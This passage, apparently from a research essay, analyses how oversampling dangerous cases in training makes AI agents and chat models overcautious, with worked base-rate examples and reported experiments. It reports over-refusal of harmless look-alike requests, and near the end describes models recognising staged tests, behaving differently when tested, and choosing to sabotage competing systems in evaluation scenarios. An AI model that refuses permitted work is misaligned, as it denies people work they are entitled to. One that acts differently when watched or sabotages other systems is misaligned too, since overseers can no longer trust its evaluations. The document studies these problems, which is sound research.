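Refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers vary more in content, so their gradients are more scattered. A hundred refusals can therefore change how the model responds to an unfamiliar request more than a hundred helpful answers can, even if every training example is labeled correctly.

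Chen and colleagues' own method removes the part of each look-alike's update that lies along the main refusal directions, and also separates the features at the final layer. But they got more encouraging results from plain fine-tuning than Lu and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues trained three chat models on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes. The share of hard look-alikes answered rose from 26% to 66% in the smaller Llama 2 model and from 20% to 59% in the larger one, but fell from 62% to 58% in Google's Gemma.

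The share of look-alikes, which was 20% here and about 1% in Lu and colleagues' training, may explain the difference. The worked example shows how much this share can matter before training converges. But the two studies also used different models, and Chen and colleagues started from chat models that already had safety training. When they used the same look-alikes for both methods, Lu and colleagues' method did better than plain fine-tuning on the hard set in all three models but slightly worse on some of the other tests. So separating the features first may be most useful when a developer has few look-alikes or gives them little weight.

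The two accounts also differ on where the model loses the distinction between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. Lu and colleagues attribute the overlap to pretraining, and found that classifiers using a model's internal features did not separate the two well. Chen and colleagues plotted the internal features of Llama 2 and found the two groups visibly separate at layer 13 of 32, with more overlap in deeper layers. Such plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the network.

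### Tendencies that spread across tasks

A shared response can also spread because it earns reward in many tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to ask before deleting any volume, whatever its label. When only copies are as common as in deployment, asking earns 0.4 less than deleting on average, but when one volume in five is an only copy, it earns 19.7 more. Enriched training would therefore favour asking everywhere at first. A policy that reads the label earns more than always asking or always deleting, so it should eventually take over, as long as the agent tries it.

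*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait spreads according to its covariance with success. In one experiment, the reward depended on the quality of each action, not on the trait. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and rarer when it correlated negatively. That experiment used a table, where a trait can become more common only because the better actions have it. With shared parameters, the trait could also spread to situations where it doesn't help.

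In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a related framework that breaks down the change in how often a trait appears into the training pressures behind it. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a hypothesis about one such pressure: more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about how to earn reward, instead of just learning behaviour that earns it. A plausible reason is that a habit useful in only one environment gets few updates, while a general strategy is reinforced in all of them.

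If the same holds for danger, many different dangerous tasks could strengthen a general habit of asking or refusing more than the same number of copies of one task would. The toy model doesn't test this, because it covers reward seeking rather than caution. Varied dangerous tasks could also teach the agent what dangerous tasks have in common, if training includes equally varied safe tasks for contrast.

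Researchers can't yet predict such spread well. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured how the others changed. The best outside entry in a contest to predict the results had a correlation of 0.36 with them, or 0.28 if its blank answers counted as predictions of no change. The highest achievable score was about 0.85.

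### What matched examples can show

Adding matched safe examples to training can also help identify why an agent is overcautious. If the danger is hidden, as in version B, adding safe volumes could only make deletion look less risky overall. Once fewer than about one episode in 200 involved a volume holding the only copy of its data, the agent would delete every volume, including those. If the danger is visible, enough matched examples should make the agent bolder in safe cases while it stays careful in dangerous ones.

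A developer therefore has to measure both dangerous and safe cases, preferably on examples outside the training data. JailbreakBench is convenient for this because it contains harmful and harmless requests in the same format. In the reinforcement-learning runs by Xue and colleagues, switching from generic to matched safe examples cut refusals of the harmless requests from 67% to 18%, and refusals of the harmful ones from 100% to 95%. The model became a little less safe, but it could tell the two kinds of request apart, since otherwise it would have refused both at the same rate.

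Such a result shows that the input contained enough information to tell most of the cases apart and that the model had the capacity to use it, so a better choice of training data could have prevented much of the earlier caution. It does not show whether the network already represented the difference, because the matched examples may have taught it. A developer could check this by testing whether a simple classifier can detect the difference from the network's internal features before the matched training begins.

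If the caution remains, the danger may be hidden, the examples may have been too few, or the training method may have been too weak. Plain fine-tuning on correct examples made Gemma slightly more cautious about the hard look-alikes. When it was trained on the same examples with Chen and colleagues' method, it answered 70% of the hard look-alikes, up from 62% at the start, and its safety scores also rose.

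## Hidden danger and the inflated base rate

Better data, more capacity or longer training can remove much of the overcaution described so far, because the agent's input shows which volumes are safe. In version B, the input doesn't show this, so the best action depends on the *base rate*, which is how often a volume holds the only copy of its data.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that an unlabelled volume is an only copy. Deleting it is worth

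(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−100) = 1 − 101*p*

and asking is worth 0.5. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5/101, which is about 0.5%, or one volume in 202. This is the *break-even probability*. The agent should therefore delete in deployment proportions, where deleting is worth 0.899, and ask in the enriched training mix, where it is worth −19.2.

Neither a larger network nor longer training would help, because −19.2 is the correct value for the mix the agent trains on. In deployment, the resulting policy asks 999 unnecessary questions for every loss it prevents. Those questions reduce reward by 499.5 in total, while preventing the loss adds 100.5.

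Oversampling changes the best policy only if the penalty for losing an only copy is between 1.5 and 499. Below that range, the agent should delete under both mixes, and above it, the agent should ask under both. A developer who isn't sure whether the true penalty is 100 or 1,000 therefore can't tell whether the enriched agent is too cautious.

A KL penalty makes this sudden switch gradual. In version A, the training mix had no effect on the best policy under a fixed penalty. In version B, with β at 10 and a reference policy that deletes 90% of volumes, the agent learns to delete 90.4% of them if it trains in deployment proportions and 56% if it trains on the enriched mix. Every change in the base rate changes the agent's behaviour a little, even if it doesn't cross the break-even point.

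### Which cues the training mix can override

Most real inputs fall somewhere between a perfect label and no label. A volume's name or age may suggest what it holds without settling the matter. The strength of such a cue is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the cue is among only copies than among replaceable volumes. Bayes' rule combines the cue with the base rate:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

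Before any cue, the odds that the volume is an only copy are 1 to 999 in deployment and 1 to 4 in training. The break-even probability corresponds to odds of 1 to 201. The agent should therefore ask whenever the likelihood ratio is above 999/201, or about 5, in deployment, but whenever it is above 4/201, or about 0.02, in training.

The agent doesn't have to know Bayes' rule for this to happen. If its table has an entry for deleting volumes with "tmp" in their names, that entry settles at the average result of those deletions. The average depends on the share of those volumes that were only copies, which depends on the training mix.

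Here are four cues with invented frequencies:

| Cue | Only copies that have it | Replaceable volumes that have it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an only copy in deployment | Chance of an only copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prod" in the name | 40% | 2% | 20 | 2% (ask) | 83% (ask) |
| More than a year old | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.2% (delete) | 33% (ask) |
| "tmp" in the name | 2% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.005% (delete) | 1.2% (ask) |
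| Rebuilt every night | 0.5% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.001% (delete) | 0.25% (delete) |

The training mix changes the best action only for the two cues with likelihood ratios between 0.02 and 5. In deployment, about one "tmp" volume in 20,000 holds the only copy of its data, yet the agent trained on the enriched mix asks about every such volume.

When danger is hidden, a case is ambiguous exactly when its likelihood ratio falls within this band, between the two thresholds. The perfect label in version A has a ratio of zero or infinity, so it lies outside every such band. With no cue, the ratio is 1, which lies inside this band but would lie outside it if copies made up only one training episode in 250. A developer can measure likelihood ratios from labelled records without looking at what the agent does.

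The upper threshold is about 250 times the lower one, the same as the ratio between the two prior odds. The payoffs affect where the band lies but not how wide it is. With a penalty of 10 instead of 100, the band would run from about 0.19 to 48. The number of jobs affected depends on how many have cues inside the band, so a developer can't infer it from the width alone.

Several weak cues can together move a case out of the band. Their likelihood ratios multiply if the cues are independent both among volumes that hold the only copy of their data and among replaceable volumes. If a "tmp" volume has a second cue with a ratio of 0.3, the combined ratio is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is low enough that even the enriched agent should delete the volume.

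Cues can also increase the reward lost to oversampling. Suppose the agent sees only whether a volume's name contains "prod". If it is trained in deployment proportions, it asks about the "prod" volumes and deletes the rest, which earns 0.929 per job, compared with 0.899 without the cue. If it is trained on the enriched mix, it still asks about everything and earns 0.5.

A developer who knows both base rates can sometimes correct the agent after training. The enriched agent's estimate for deleting a "tmp" volume is −0.25, which implies a 1.2% chance that the volume is an only copy. Dividing the odds by 250 and recalculating gives a value of 0.995, so the agent should delete. The correction works because there are only two possible outcomes and the developer knows the value of each. A policy that stores only its choice of action can't be corrected this way, because it asks about both "tmp"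 and "prod" volumes and keeps no record of how they differ.

The correction also needs the deployment base rate, which the developer may have to estimate from a limited number of records. *A Black-Box Debiasing Framework for Conditional Sampling* (2025) shows that no estimate of the probability after a cue can be right on average for every possible base rate, even if the likelihood ratio is known exactly. The average of any such estimate is a polynomial in the base rate, while the true probability is a ratio of two polynomials. But small errors have limited effects. A developer who overestimates the prior odds by a factor of two will make the agent too cautious only about cues with likelihood ratios between about 2.5 and 5.

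### States that look alike

Longer tasks involve the same averaging. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what Q-learning converges to when several states produce the same input and the agent has no memory. If the agent explores in a fixed way that keeps trying every action, its estimate for action *a* after input *X* settles at

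*Q*(*X*, *a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*|*X*, *a*) [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*X*′|*s*, *a*) maxₐ′ *Q*(*X*′, *a*′) ]

This resembles the Bellman equation but adds *P*(*s*|*X*, *a*), which is how often the hidden state was *s* when the agent saw *X* and took action *a* during training. In version B, this frequency is the training mix, and the formula reduces to 1 − 101*p*. In a longer task, the frequency also depends on how the agent behaved while it was learning, so two agents with the same starting states can reach different estimates.

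Hidden danger late in a task can affect even the decisions the agent makes earlier, when it can still see the danger. Suppose the agent starts on a machine accurately labeled "test" or "live". It can ask the owner, which earns a reward of 0.5, or open a clean-up tool, which earns nothing immediately. The tool's screen looks the same on every machine and has a single button. Pressing it earns +1 on a test machine and −100 on a live one. The best policy is to open the tool on test machines and ask on live ones.

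With γ at 0.9, Q-learning cannot find this policy. If the agent explores by opening the tool equally often on both kinds of machine, the tool's screen gets a single value, 1 − 101*p*, where *p* is now the share of live machines. Opening the tool is worth 0.9 times that value, whatever the label shows. If one machine in 1,000 is live, opening the tool is worth 0.81, so the agent opens it on every machine, including those labelled "live". If one in five is live, opening it is worth −17.3, so the agent asks on every machine, including those labelled "test".

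A method that updates its first estimate only after the final result would get this right under either mix, because it would learn that opening the tool leads to +1 on test machines and −100 on live ones. Singh and colleagues describe a similar failure. Two inputs lead to the same third input, but only one of them is reliably followed by a reward of 2. A method that looks one step ahead gives both inputs the same value, while averaging the total reward of whole episodes distinguishes them.

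The tool's screen offers only one action, so the two hidden states behind it share the same best action, but confusing them can still be harmful. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman restate their 2006 results on when a learner can treat different states as one. If the merged states have the same best action and that action is worth the same in each, the best policy for the simplified problem is also best for the original, but it may not be if the action's value differs between them.

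States whose values are nearly equal are safe to merge under any training mix. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017), the reward for a merged state is a weighted average of the rewards for the states inside it, using any nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Oversampling changes these weights. Abel and colleagues prove that if the optimal values of every action differ by at most ε between merged states, the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², whatever the weights are.

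When rewards are scaled between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, an ε of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.2 out of a possible 10. The bound is useless in version B because the value of deleting a volume differs between the two kinds by the whole range of rewards.

When states are hidden, the earlier result that one policy is best from every starting state no longer holds. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the same choice after an ambiguous input helps episodes that began in one state and harms those that began in another. They conclude that "the best policy" has no clear meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each input. They prefer to maximise the average reward per time step, which weights each input by how often it occurs. A developer who oversamples dangerous states without correcting for the oversampling also sets these weights, perhaps without noticing.

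*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes two states that look alike. One action earns a large reward in the first state and incurs a large loss in the second, and another does the reverse. A third, cautious action incurs a moderate loss in both and leads somewhere safe. An agent that can see the state never needs the cautious action, but one that can't may have to choose it to avoid a catastrophe.

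Hidden states also make training less dependable. Müller and Montúfar (2021) note in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that, even with a full table, a policy without memory can get stuck at a point where no small change improves it, although a better policy exists. The training mix could then affect where the agent gets stuck as well as which policy is best.

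### When a curriculum changes the base rate

In *unsupervised environment design*, a program called the teacher, rather than a developer, chooses training environments, or levels, to suit what the agent still needs to learn. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the goal as an agent that copes with every setting of the environment. When some settings are hidden, no single policy may be best for all of them, and the teacher's choices affect which settings the agent favours.

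Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Let θ stand for the settings that the teacher controls, such as whether a road is icy, and let τ be everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. The value of following policy π from that point is

*V*(π|τ) ∝ Σ_θ *P*(θ) *P*(τ|θ) *V*(π|τ, θ)

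The three factors are the base rate of each setting, the probability of the agent's history under that setting, and what the policy would earn from here if that were the true setting. The ∝ means the sum must still be divided by the overall probability of the history. The teacher changes only the base rate, *P*(θ).

Changing the mix is harmless if the history shows for certain which setting is the true one. *P*(τ|θ) is then zero for all the others, so only one term of the sum remains. Dividing by the overall probability of the history cancels the base rate in that term, so the policy has the same value under both mixes.

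As with tables, training has to cover every case. The proof requires the two mixes to have the same *support*, meaning that they give positive probability to the same settings. Jiang and colleagues point out that the problem doesn't arise when the teacher varies only the agent's goal, because the agent can see its goal.

These two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When the history leaves some doubt, the base rate can affect the policy's value, but it changes the best action only if the likelihood ratio falls inside the band.

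Many teachers choose levels by *regret*, which is how much more the best policy for a level would have earned than the agent did. In version B, such a teacher tends to move the mix towards the break-even point. While the agent deletes everything, regret is highest on volumes that are the only copy, so the teacher shows more of them. Once the agent starts asking about everything, regret remains only on replaceable volumes, so the teacher shows more of those.

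The two balance when one volume in 202 is an only copy and the agent deletes 0.5% of all volumes. This minimises the agent's worst-case regret, but in deployment the agent earns about 0.502 per job, compared with 0.899 for deleting everything.

### Choosing a fruit

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game. The agent passes through up to eight rooms, and in the last one it eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, so always choosing it earns 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 3. The apple becomes the better choice only if it is correct in more than 10/13 of levels (about 77%), so a small change in the training mix could reverse the best policy.

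The experiment compared three ways of choosing levels, with ten training runs each. Random levels in the true proportions gave an average reward of about 1, because the agent had trouble learning to get through the rooms. A regret-based teacher that controlled both the number of rooms and the correct fruit did worst. Its share of apple levels swung widely during training, as expected from the regret argument. A teacher that could vary the number of rooms but had to keep apples correct in 70% of levels did best.

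After 200 million steps, neither random levels nor the unrestricted teacher had produced an agent that consistently ate the banana. Random levels had the right proportions, so a distorted base rate can't explain their failure. Comparing the two teachers gives better evidence of the base rate's effect, because both could make the rooms gradually harder. Jiang and colleagues also tried levels in which the apple was correct 50% or 30% of the time. The unrestricted teacher did less harm the farther the true share was from 77%, which fits the break-even calculation.

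### Driving on black ice

The second experiment is closer to the volume example because it includes a rare, hidden danger. An agent drives a simulated racing car and sees the track as an image. Some sections have black ice, which is invisible in the image and makes it impossible to accelerate or brake. The amount of ice varies between tracks and averages about 6% of sections. Jiang and colleagues expected that a curriculum might show the agent too much ice and teach it to drive slowly even in good weather.

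They compared four methods: random tracks, a regret-based teacher with no correction, the same teacher with ice kept in its true proportions, and their own method, SAMPLR, which lets the teacher choose the ice but corrects what the agent learns from it. The table gives each method's average score on unfamiliar Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs, with the standard error.

| Ice on the test track | Random tracks | Uncorrected teacher | Ice in true proportions | SAMPLR |
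|---|---|---|---|---|
| True proportions | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of sections | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

The uncorrected teacher has the lowest average in every row. In the true proportions, its agents scored 75 points lower than agents trained with the ice fixed, a gap of more than three standard errors. They scored only 38 points lower than agents trained on random tracks, a difference that could be chance.

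The uncorrected teacher gave its agents too little ice, so this result does not demonstrate overcaution. The agents drove over less ice per section than agents trained on random tracks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher favored ice-free tracks because easier tracks allow higher scores, which leave more room for regret. The agents' poor results on icy tracks fit that explanation. An agent trained on too much ice would probably have done worst on dry tracks and relatively well on icy ones. The experiment therefore supports the general point that a distorted hidden base rate can lower performance, but here the rate of danger was too low, while developers who oversample danger worry that it will be too high.

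SAMPLR gives more relevant evidence. Its agents met more ice than any others, yet when tested in the true proportions, they scored as well as agents trained with the ice fixed, so the extra danger did not make them noticeably too cautious. But no agent met that much ice without the correction, so the experiment can't show how much caution the correction prevented.

SAMPLR's advantage on very icy tracks is less certain than reported. The reported *p*-values are below 0.001 at 40% and 60% ice, but its lead over the next-best method is about two and a half standard errors in both cases, based on the errors in the table. At 80% ice, the lead is about one and a half standard errors.

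### Correcting the outcomes instead of the mix

SAMPLR lets the teacher decide which situations the agent gets into, but makes the agent learn from outcomes that occur at their true rates. At each step, it copies the car's exact position and speed into a second simulator. There it redraws the ice on all the sections ahead, using the true base rate and what the agent has met so far. If 3 of the first 30 sections were icy, for example, it makes 8.7% of the remaining ones icy on average, regardless of how many the teacher had made icy. It then tries the agent's action in the second simulator, and the agent learns from that result instead of the one on the original track.

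The proof that this works is almost the same as for tables, with histories in place of states. The value of each action after a history now reflects the true base rate, and the teacher affects only how often each history occurs. The guarantee again assumes that training finds the best policy, and covers only histories that occur in training.

Unlike the importance weights that Ciosek and Whiteson used, this correction never multiplies an episode by an enormous number. But it requires a simulator that the developer can reset to any state, and it requires the true base rate. Jiang and colleagues knew the base rate exactly in the driving experiment because they had chosen it. A developer of coding agents would have to estimate how often unlabelled volumes are only copies.

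In version B, the method would have no advantage over training in deployment proportions. Every volume looks the same until the episode ends, so oversampling only the copies doesn't put the agent in any new situation. The fruit game is similar, where SAMPLR amounts to keeping the correct fruit in its true proportions. On an icy road, the danger changes what happens next. A skidding car is in a situation the agent rarely meets on ordinary tracks, and extra ice lets the agent practise handling it. Oversampling hidden danger is therefore most useful when the agent can still act after the danger appears.

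More recent work on such curricula has focused on other problems. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) also studies how a teacher changes the distribution of experience, but as a source of unstable training. The agent's learning changes which states it visits within each level while the teacher changes the mix of levels, so the value estimates have to adjust to both changes at once. This difficulty can arise even when the agent sees the full state, and solving it would not correct a distorted base rate.

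*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with *learnability*. If the agent succeeds on a level with probability *u*, the level's learnability is *u*(1 − *u*), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Choosing levels by learnability can also change how often hidden dangers appear in training. A track the agent completes half the time scores 0.25, while one it completes 99.9% of the time scores about 0.001. If hidden ice accounts for the difference, a teacher that samples in proportion to these scores will choose the icy track about 250 times as often as a dry one. Without a correction, the agent will learn to drive as though ice were that common.

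## Inspection, memory and cues the agent has not learned to read

In version B, the agent could only delete a volume or ask its owner. Real agents can often look for more evidence, for example in the backup records, so their actions partly determine how much danger stays hidden.

### Paying to look first

Suppose the agent in version B can also inspect the backup records at a cost of *k*, and the records always show whether the volume is the only copy. It can then delete replaceable volumes for +1 and ask about only copies for +0.5. If *p* is the share of only copies, inspecting is worth

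(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.5 − *k* = 1 − 0.5*p* − *k*

Deleting without looking is worth 1 − 101*p*, so inspecting is better when *p* is above *k*/100.5. Inspecting is also better than asking when *k* is below 0.5(1 − *p*).

| Cost of inspecting | Best action, only copies 1 in 1,000 | Best action, only copies 1 in 5 | Deployment reward after training at 1 in 1,000 | Deployment reward after training at 1 in 5 |
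|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Inspect | Inspect | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | Delete | Inspect | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.45 | Delete | Ask | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If each inspection reduces the reward by an amount *k* that is less than about 0.10, the agent inspects under both training mixes, so oversampling changes nothing even though the danger is hidden until the agent looks. When *k* is between 0.10 and 0.40, oversampling makes the agent inspect volumes that it should delete, which lowers the deployment reward by *k* − 0.1005 per job. Above 0.40, the agent trained on the enriched mix asks about everything again. A developer can therefore limit overcaution by reducing the reward lost to each inspection, without changing the training mix.

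Oversampling also affects more volumes when the agent has the option to inspect. In the last section, the enriched agent deleted volumes that were rebuilt every night, because just 0.25% of them were sole copies in training. If the penalty for inspecting is 0.2, it will check those too. Each unnecessary inspection carries a smaller penalty than an unnecessary question, but there are more of them.

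Oversampling also makes an imperfect check look worse than it is. Suppose the backup records wrongly show 1% of only copies as replaceable. In the enriched mix, this error lowers the value of inspecting with a 0.2 penalty from 0.70 to just below 0.50, so the agent would do slightly better by asking. In deployment, the same error lowers the value of inspecting by only 0.001.

### Learning when a check is worth its cost

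An agent may check too often or too rarely even when training gives it the right incentives. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied this with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ, or commit to one. The best rule is to commit to the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it.

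Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, followed the best strategy in 94% of games when its prompt gave the probability for each box, which shows that even a small model can do this kind of reasoning. When the prompt left them out, it followed the best strategy in 23% of games, but this figure is hard to interpret because the best strategy depends on probabilities the model didn't have.

A more realistic task required the agent to load a data file without knowing its format. The file name gave a clue to each of three formatting details, and the most likely guess was right about 67% of the time. The agent could test one detail or run its code straight away. Each action reduced the final reward by an amount that varied from task to task. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent still ran at least one test before its first attempt at the code in every task, even when running the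 code reduced the reward only slightly. When the prompt also gave probabilities estimated from the file name, the trained agent adapted its first move to the size of these reductions.

The average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, so the fixed habit did not reduce reward much here. The untrained model also tested first every time, so reinforcement learning failed to remove the habit but didn't create it.

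Stating the probabilities could also help with oversampling. If every training prompt gives the true share of only copies for that kind of job, the agent sees that share, and the best action for a given share doesn't depend on how often it appears in training. An agent could train mostly on jobs where the share is 1 in 5 and then work on jobs where it is 1 in 1,000, as long as its training included some jobs with low shares. Ding and colleagues didn't test this with rare dangers.

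### Remembering earlier evidence

An agent can recognize danger from what it remembers, without a new inspection. In the last section, Q-learning failed on the clean-up tool because the tool's screen looked the same on test and live machines. If the agent remembers the machine's label, it can learn a separate value for pressing the button on each kind of machine, so it learns the best policy under either mix of test and live machines.

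An agent with memory can also combine weak cues. Suppose an agent that can't inspect sees a series of independent cues, each 30% as common among only copies as among replaceable volumes. After training on the enriched mix, it should ask every time if it sees only the latest cue, but if it remembers them all, it should delete after the fourth, when the chance of an only copy has fallen to 0.2%.

An agent can use its memory in this way only if it has learned how to weigh the evidence, and it learns that from the training mix. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested agents with memory that had trained across many related prediction and gambling tasks. They found that the agents behaved much like ideal Bayesian agents, which start from the true frequencies of the training tasks and update them as evidence arrives. The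 training mix therefore serves as the agent's *prior*, its estimate before it has seen anything of the current task.

It helps to vary the rate of danger in training as well as raise it. Suppose half the training episodes come from companies where one volume in five holds the only copy of its data, and half from companies where one in 1,000 does. At a new company, an ideal agent starts by asking owners before it deletes anything, and their replies show whether each volume was replaceable. After 18 replaceable volumes in a row, the next one has less than a 0.5% chance of holding an only copy, so the agent begins deleting without asking. An agent trained only at the one-in-five rate would have no reason to stop asking, however many replaceable volumes it saw.

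Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the mix of tasks changes after training. Their simulated robots had to find hidden targets or move through unknown winds, learning about each task by trial and error. Standard agents did worse the further the new mix was from the training mix, even after some extra training on the new mix. Ajay and colleagues trained several policies, each for a different amount of change, and used up to 250 trial runs to pick the most suitable. Their method did at least as well as the standard ones on the original mix and better on strongly shifted mixes.

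The policy prepared for the largest change did poorly when the actual change was small. Ajay and colleagues call it conservative, but in these tasks that seems to mean searching too widely, not avoiding risk. In a simplified search task, they find that an agent does worse if it prepares for either too large or too small a change. The extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the expected and actual changes, with the larger divided by the smaller.

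### Danger that is visible but not yet learned

An agent can also be uncertain because it hasn't learned what a visible cue means. Suppose every volume in version A has an accurate label, but the wording differs between companies. An agent that sees "cold-tier-7" for the first time can't tell from the label whether the volume is safe to delete.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that such an agent faces the same problem as one whose input really does hide the state. Let *D* be everything that training has revealed, and let *M* stand for an environment that is consistent with it. Several environments usually are, because the training data doesn't settle how unfamiliar situations work. If *J*_M(π) is what policy π would earn in environment *M*, its expected reward in deployment is

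*J*(π) = Σ_M *P*(*M*|*D*) *J*_M(π)

This is also the average reward in an imaginary task where *M* is drawn at random at the start of each episode and hidden from the agent. That task is partially observed, even if the agent can see the full state within each *M*. Ghosh and colleagues call it an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable decision problem where the hidden information is what the agent has not learned. The result assumes that *P*(*M*|*D*) gives the right probabilities.

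The label "cold-tier-7" means "replaceable" in one of two candidate environments and "only copy" in the other. If the second environment has probability *p*, deleting is worth 1 − 101*p*, as in version B.

One of their proofs uses nearly the same numbers. An action earns 1 in most candidate environments but loses *c* in the rest, which have a combined probability of ε. Its average value per step is 1 − (*c* + 1)ε. With *c* at 100 and ε at 1%, the average is −0.01, although the action is best in 99% of the environments. Choosing at random between this action and doing nothing would lose half as much.

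Another proof shows that the best policy may rely on an action that isn't the best choice in any candidate environment. Inspection is one such action, because an agent that already knew what the label meant would do better not to check. But if one policy is best in every candidate environment, the agent doesn't need to know which environment it is in.

Ordinary training doesn't prepare an agent for this uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. With enough training, the robot learns to read every map in its training zoos, so it never has a reason to look through the windows. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better there by looking through the windows.

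They also trained a DQN to name the item of clothing in a picture, using 10,000 training images. The agent lost one point for each wrong guess and could guess again, up to 20 times. The trained agent either got an unfamiliar image right the first time or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. An agent that remembered its wrong guesses and did not repeat them did better on new images, although both agents did equally well in training.

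Oversampling danger may therefore have little effect on an agent trained on a fixed set of volume labels. Once the agent can read all of them, inspecting only lowers its reward, whatever the training mix. If the developer keeps introducing labels that the agent can't yet read, the agent can learn to inspect, but how readily it does so also depends on the mix. With a penalty of 0.2 per inspection, it would learn to inspect if one unfamiliar label in five marked an only copy, and to delete without inspecting if one in 1,000 did.

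Ghosh and colleagues tested a practical method, LEEP, on Procgen, a set of video games with software-generated levels. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for straying from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as training continued and ended up scoring lower than its random starting policy, while LEEP didn't show this decline.

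Four separate policies without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by a smaller margin, so part of the gain came from having several policies. The experiments show that more training on a narrow set of situations can make an agent worse in new ones, even when the screen contains the information it needs. They don't isolate the effect of hidden knowledge, and the games contain no rare disasters.

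### Scenarios that look staged

Dangerous training episodes are often artificial, which can give the agent a cue that it will not have in deployment. Suppose a developer generates all the only-copy episodes for version B with a program that uses placeholder names, and takes the replaceable ones from real jobs. The agent can then get the highest possible score, 0.9 per training episode, by asking whenever it sees a placeholder name and deleting otherwise. In deployment there are no placeholder names, so the agent deletes everything, as it would without oversampling.

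Using the same program to write safe episodes helps, because the agent then can't tell from the style whether an episode is dangerous. It could still learn one rate of danger for artificial jobs and another for real ones. This protects it against overcaution in deployment when the danger is hidden, but may keep it from applying what it learned to real jobs when the danger is visible.

If an agent does not become overcautious after oversampling, that is weak evidence that it can recognise danger, because it may have recognised only the training scenarios. To tell the difference, a developer needs to test the agent on dangerous cases that look like real work.

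Agents can notice surprisingly small signs that a situation is staged. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), language-model agents looked after astronauts in a simulated habitat. Some early versions noticed equipment readings that were all zero, placeholder names for the crew, or repeated timestamps, and concluded that they were in a simulation. After the researchers fixed these details, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, though this doesn't prove that they believed the habitat was real.

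Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that leading models can tell test transcripts from real ones well above chance. It also cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who strengthened or weakened models' internal representation of being tested and found that this changed safety-related behaviour in different directions for different models.

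According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning about being tested had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open-weight models, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In another experiment, training a model on documents about how safety tests are designed raised its safety scores, although the model never mentioned being tested. A developer therefore can't rule out that an agent behaves differently when tested just by searching its reasoning for mentions of testing.

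Anthropic's work on Claude provides more direct evidence about training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of declining the unethical option. Misbehaviour on similar tests fell from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons. However, training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit.

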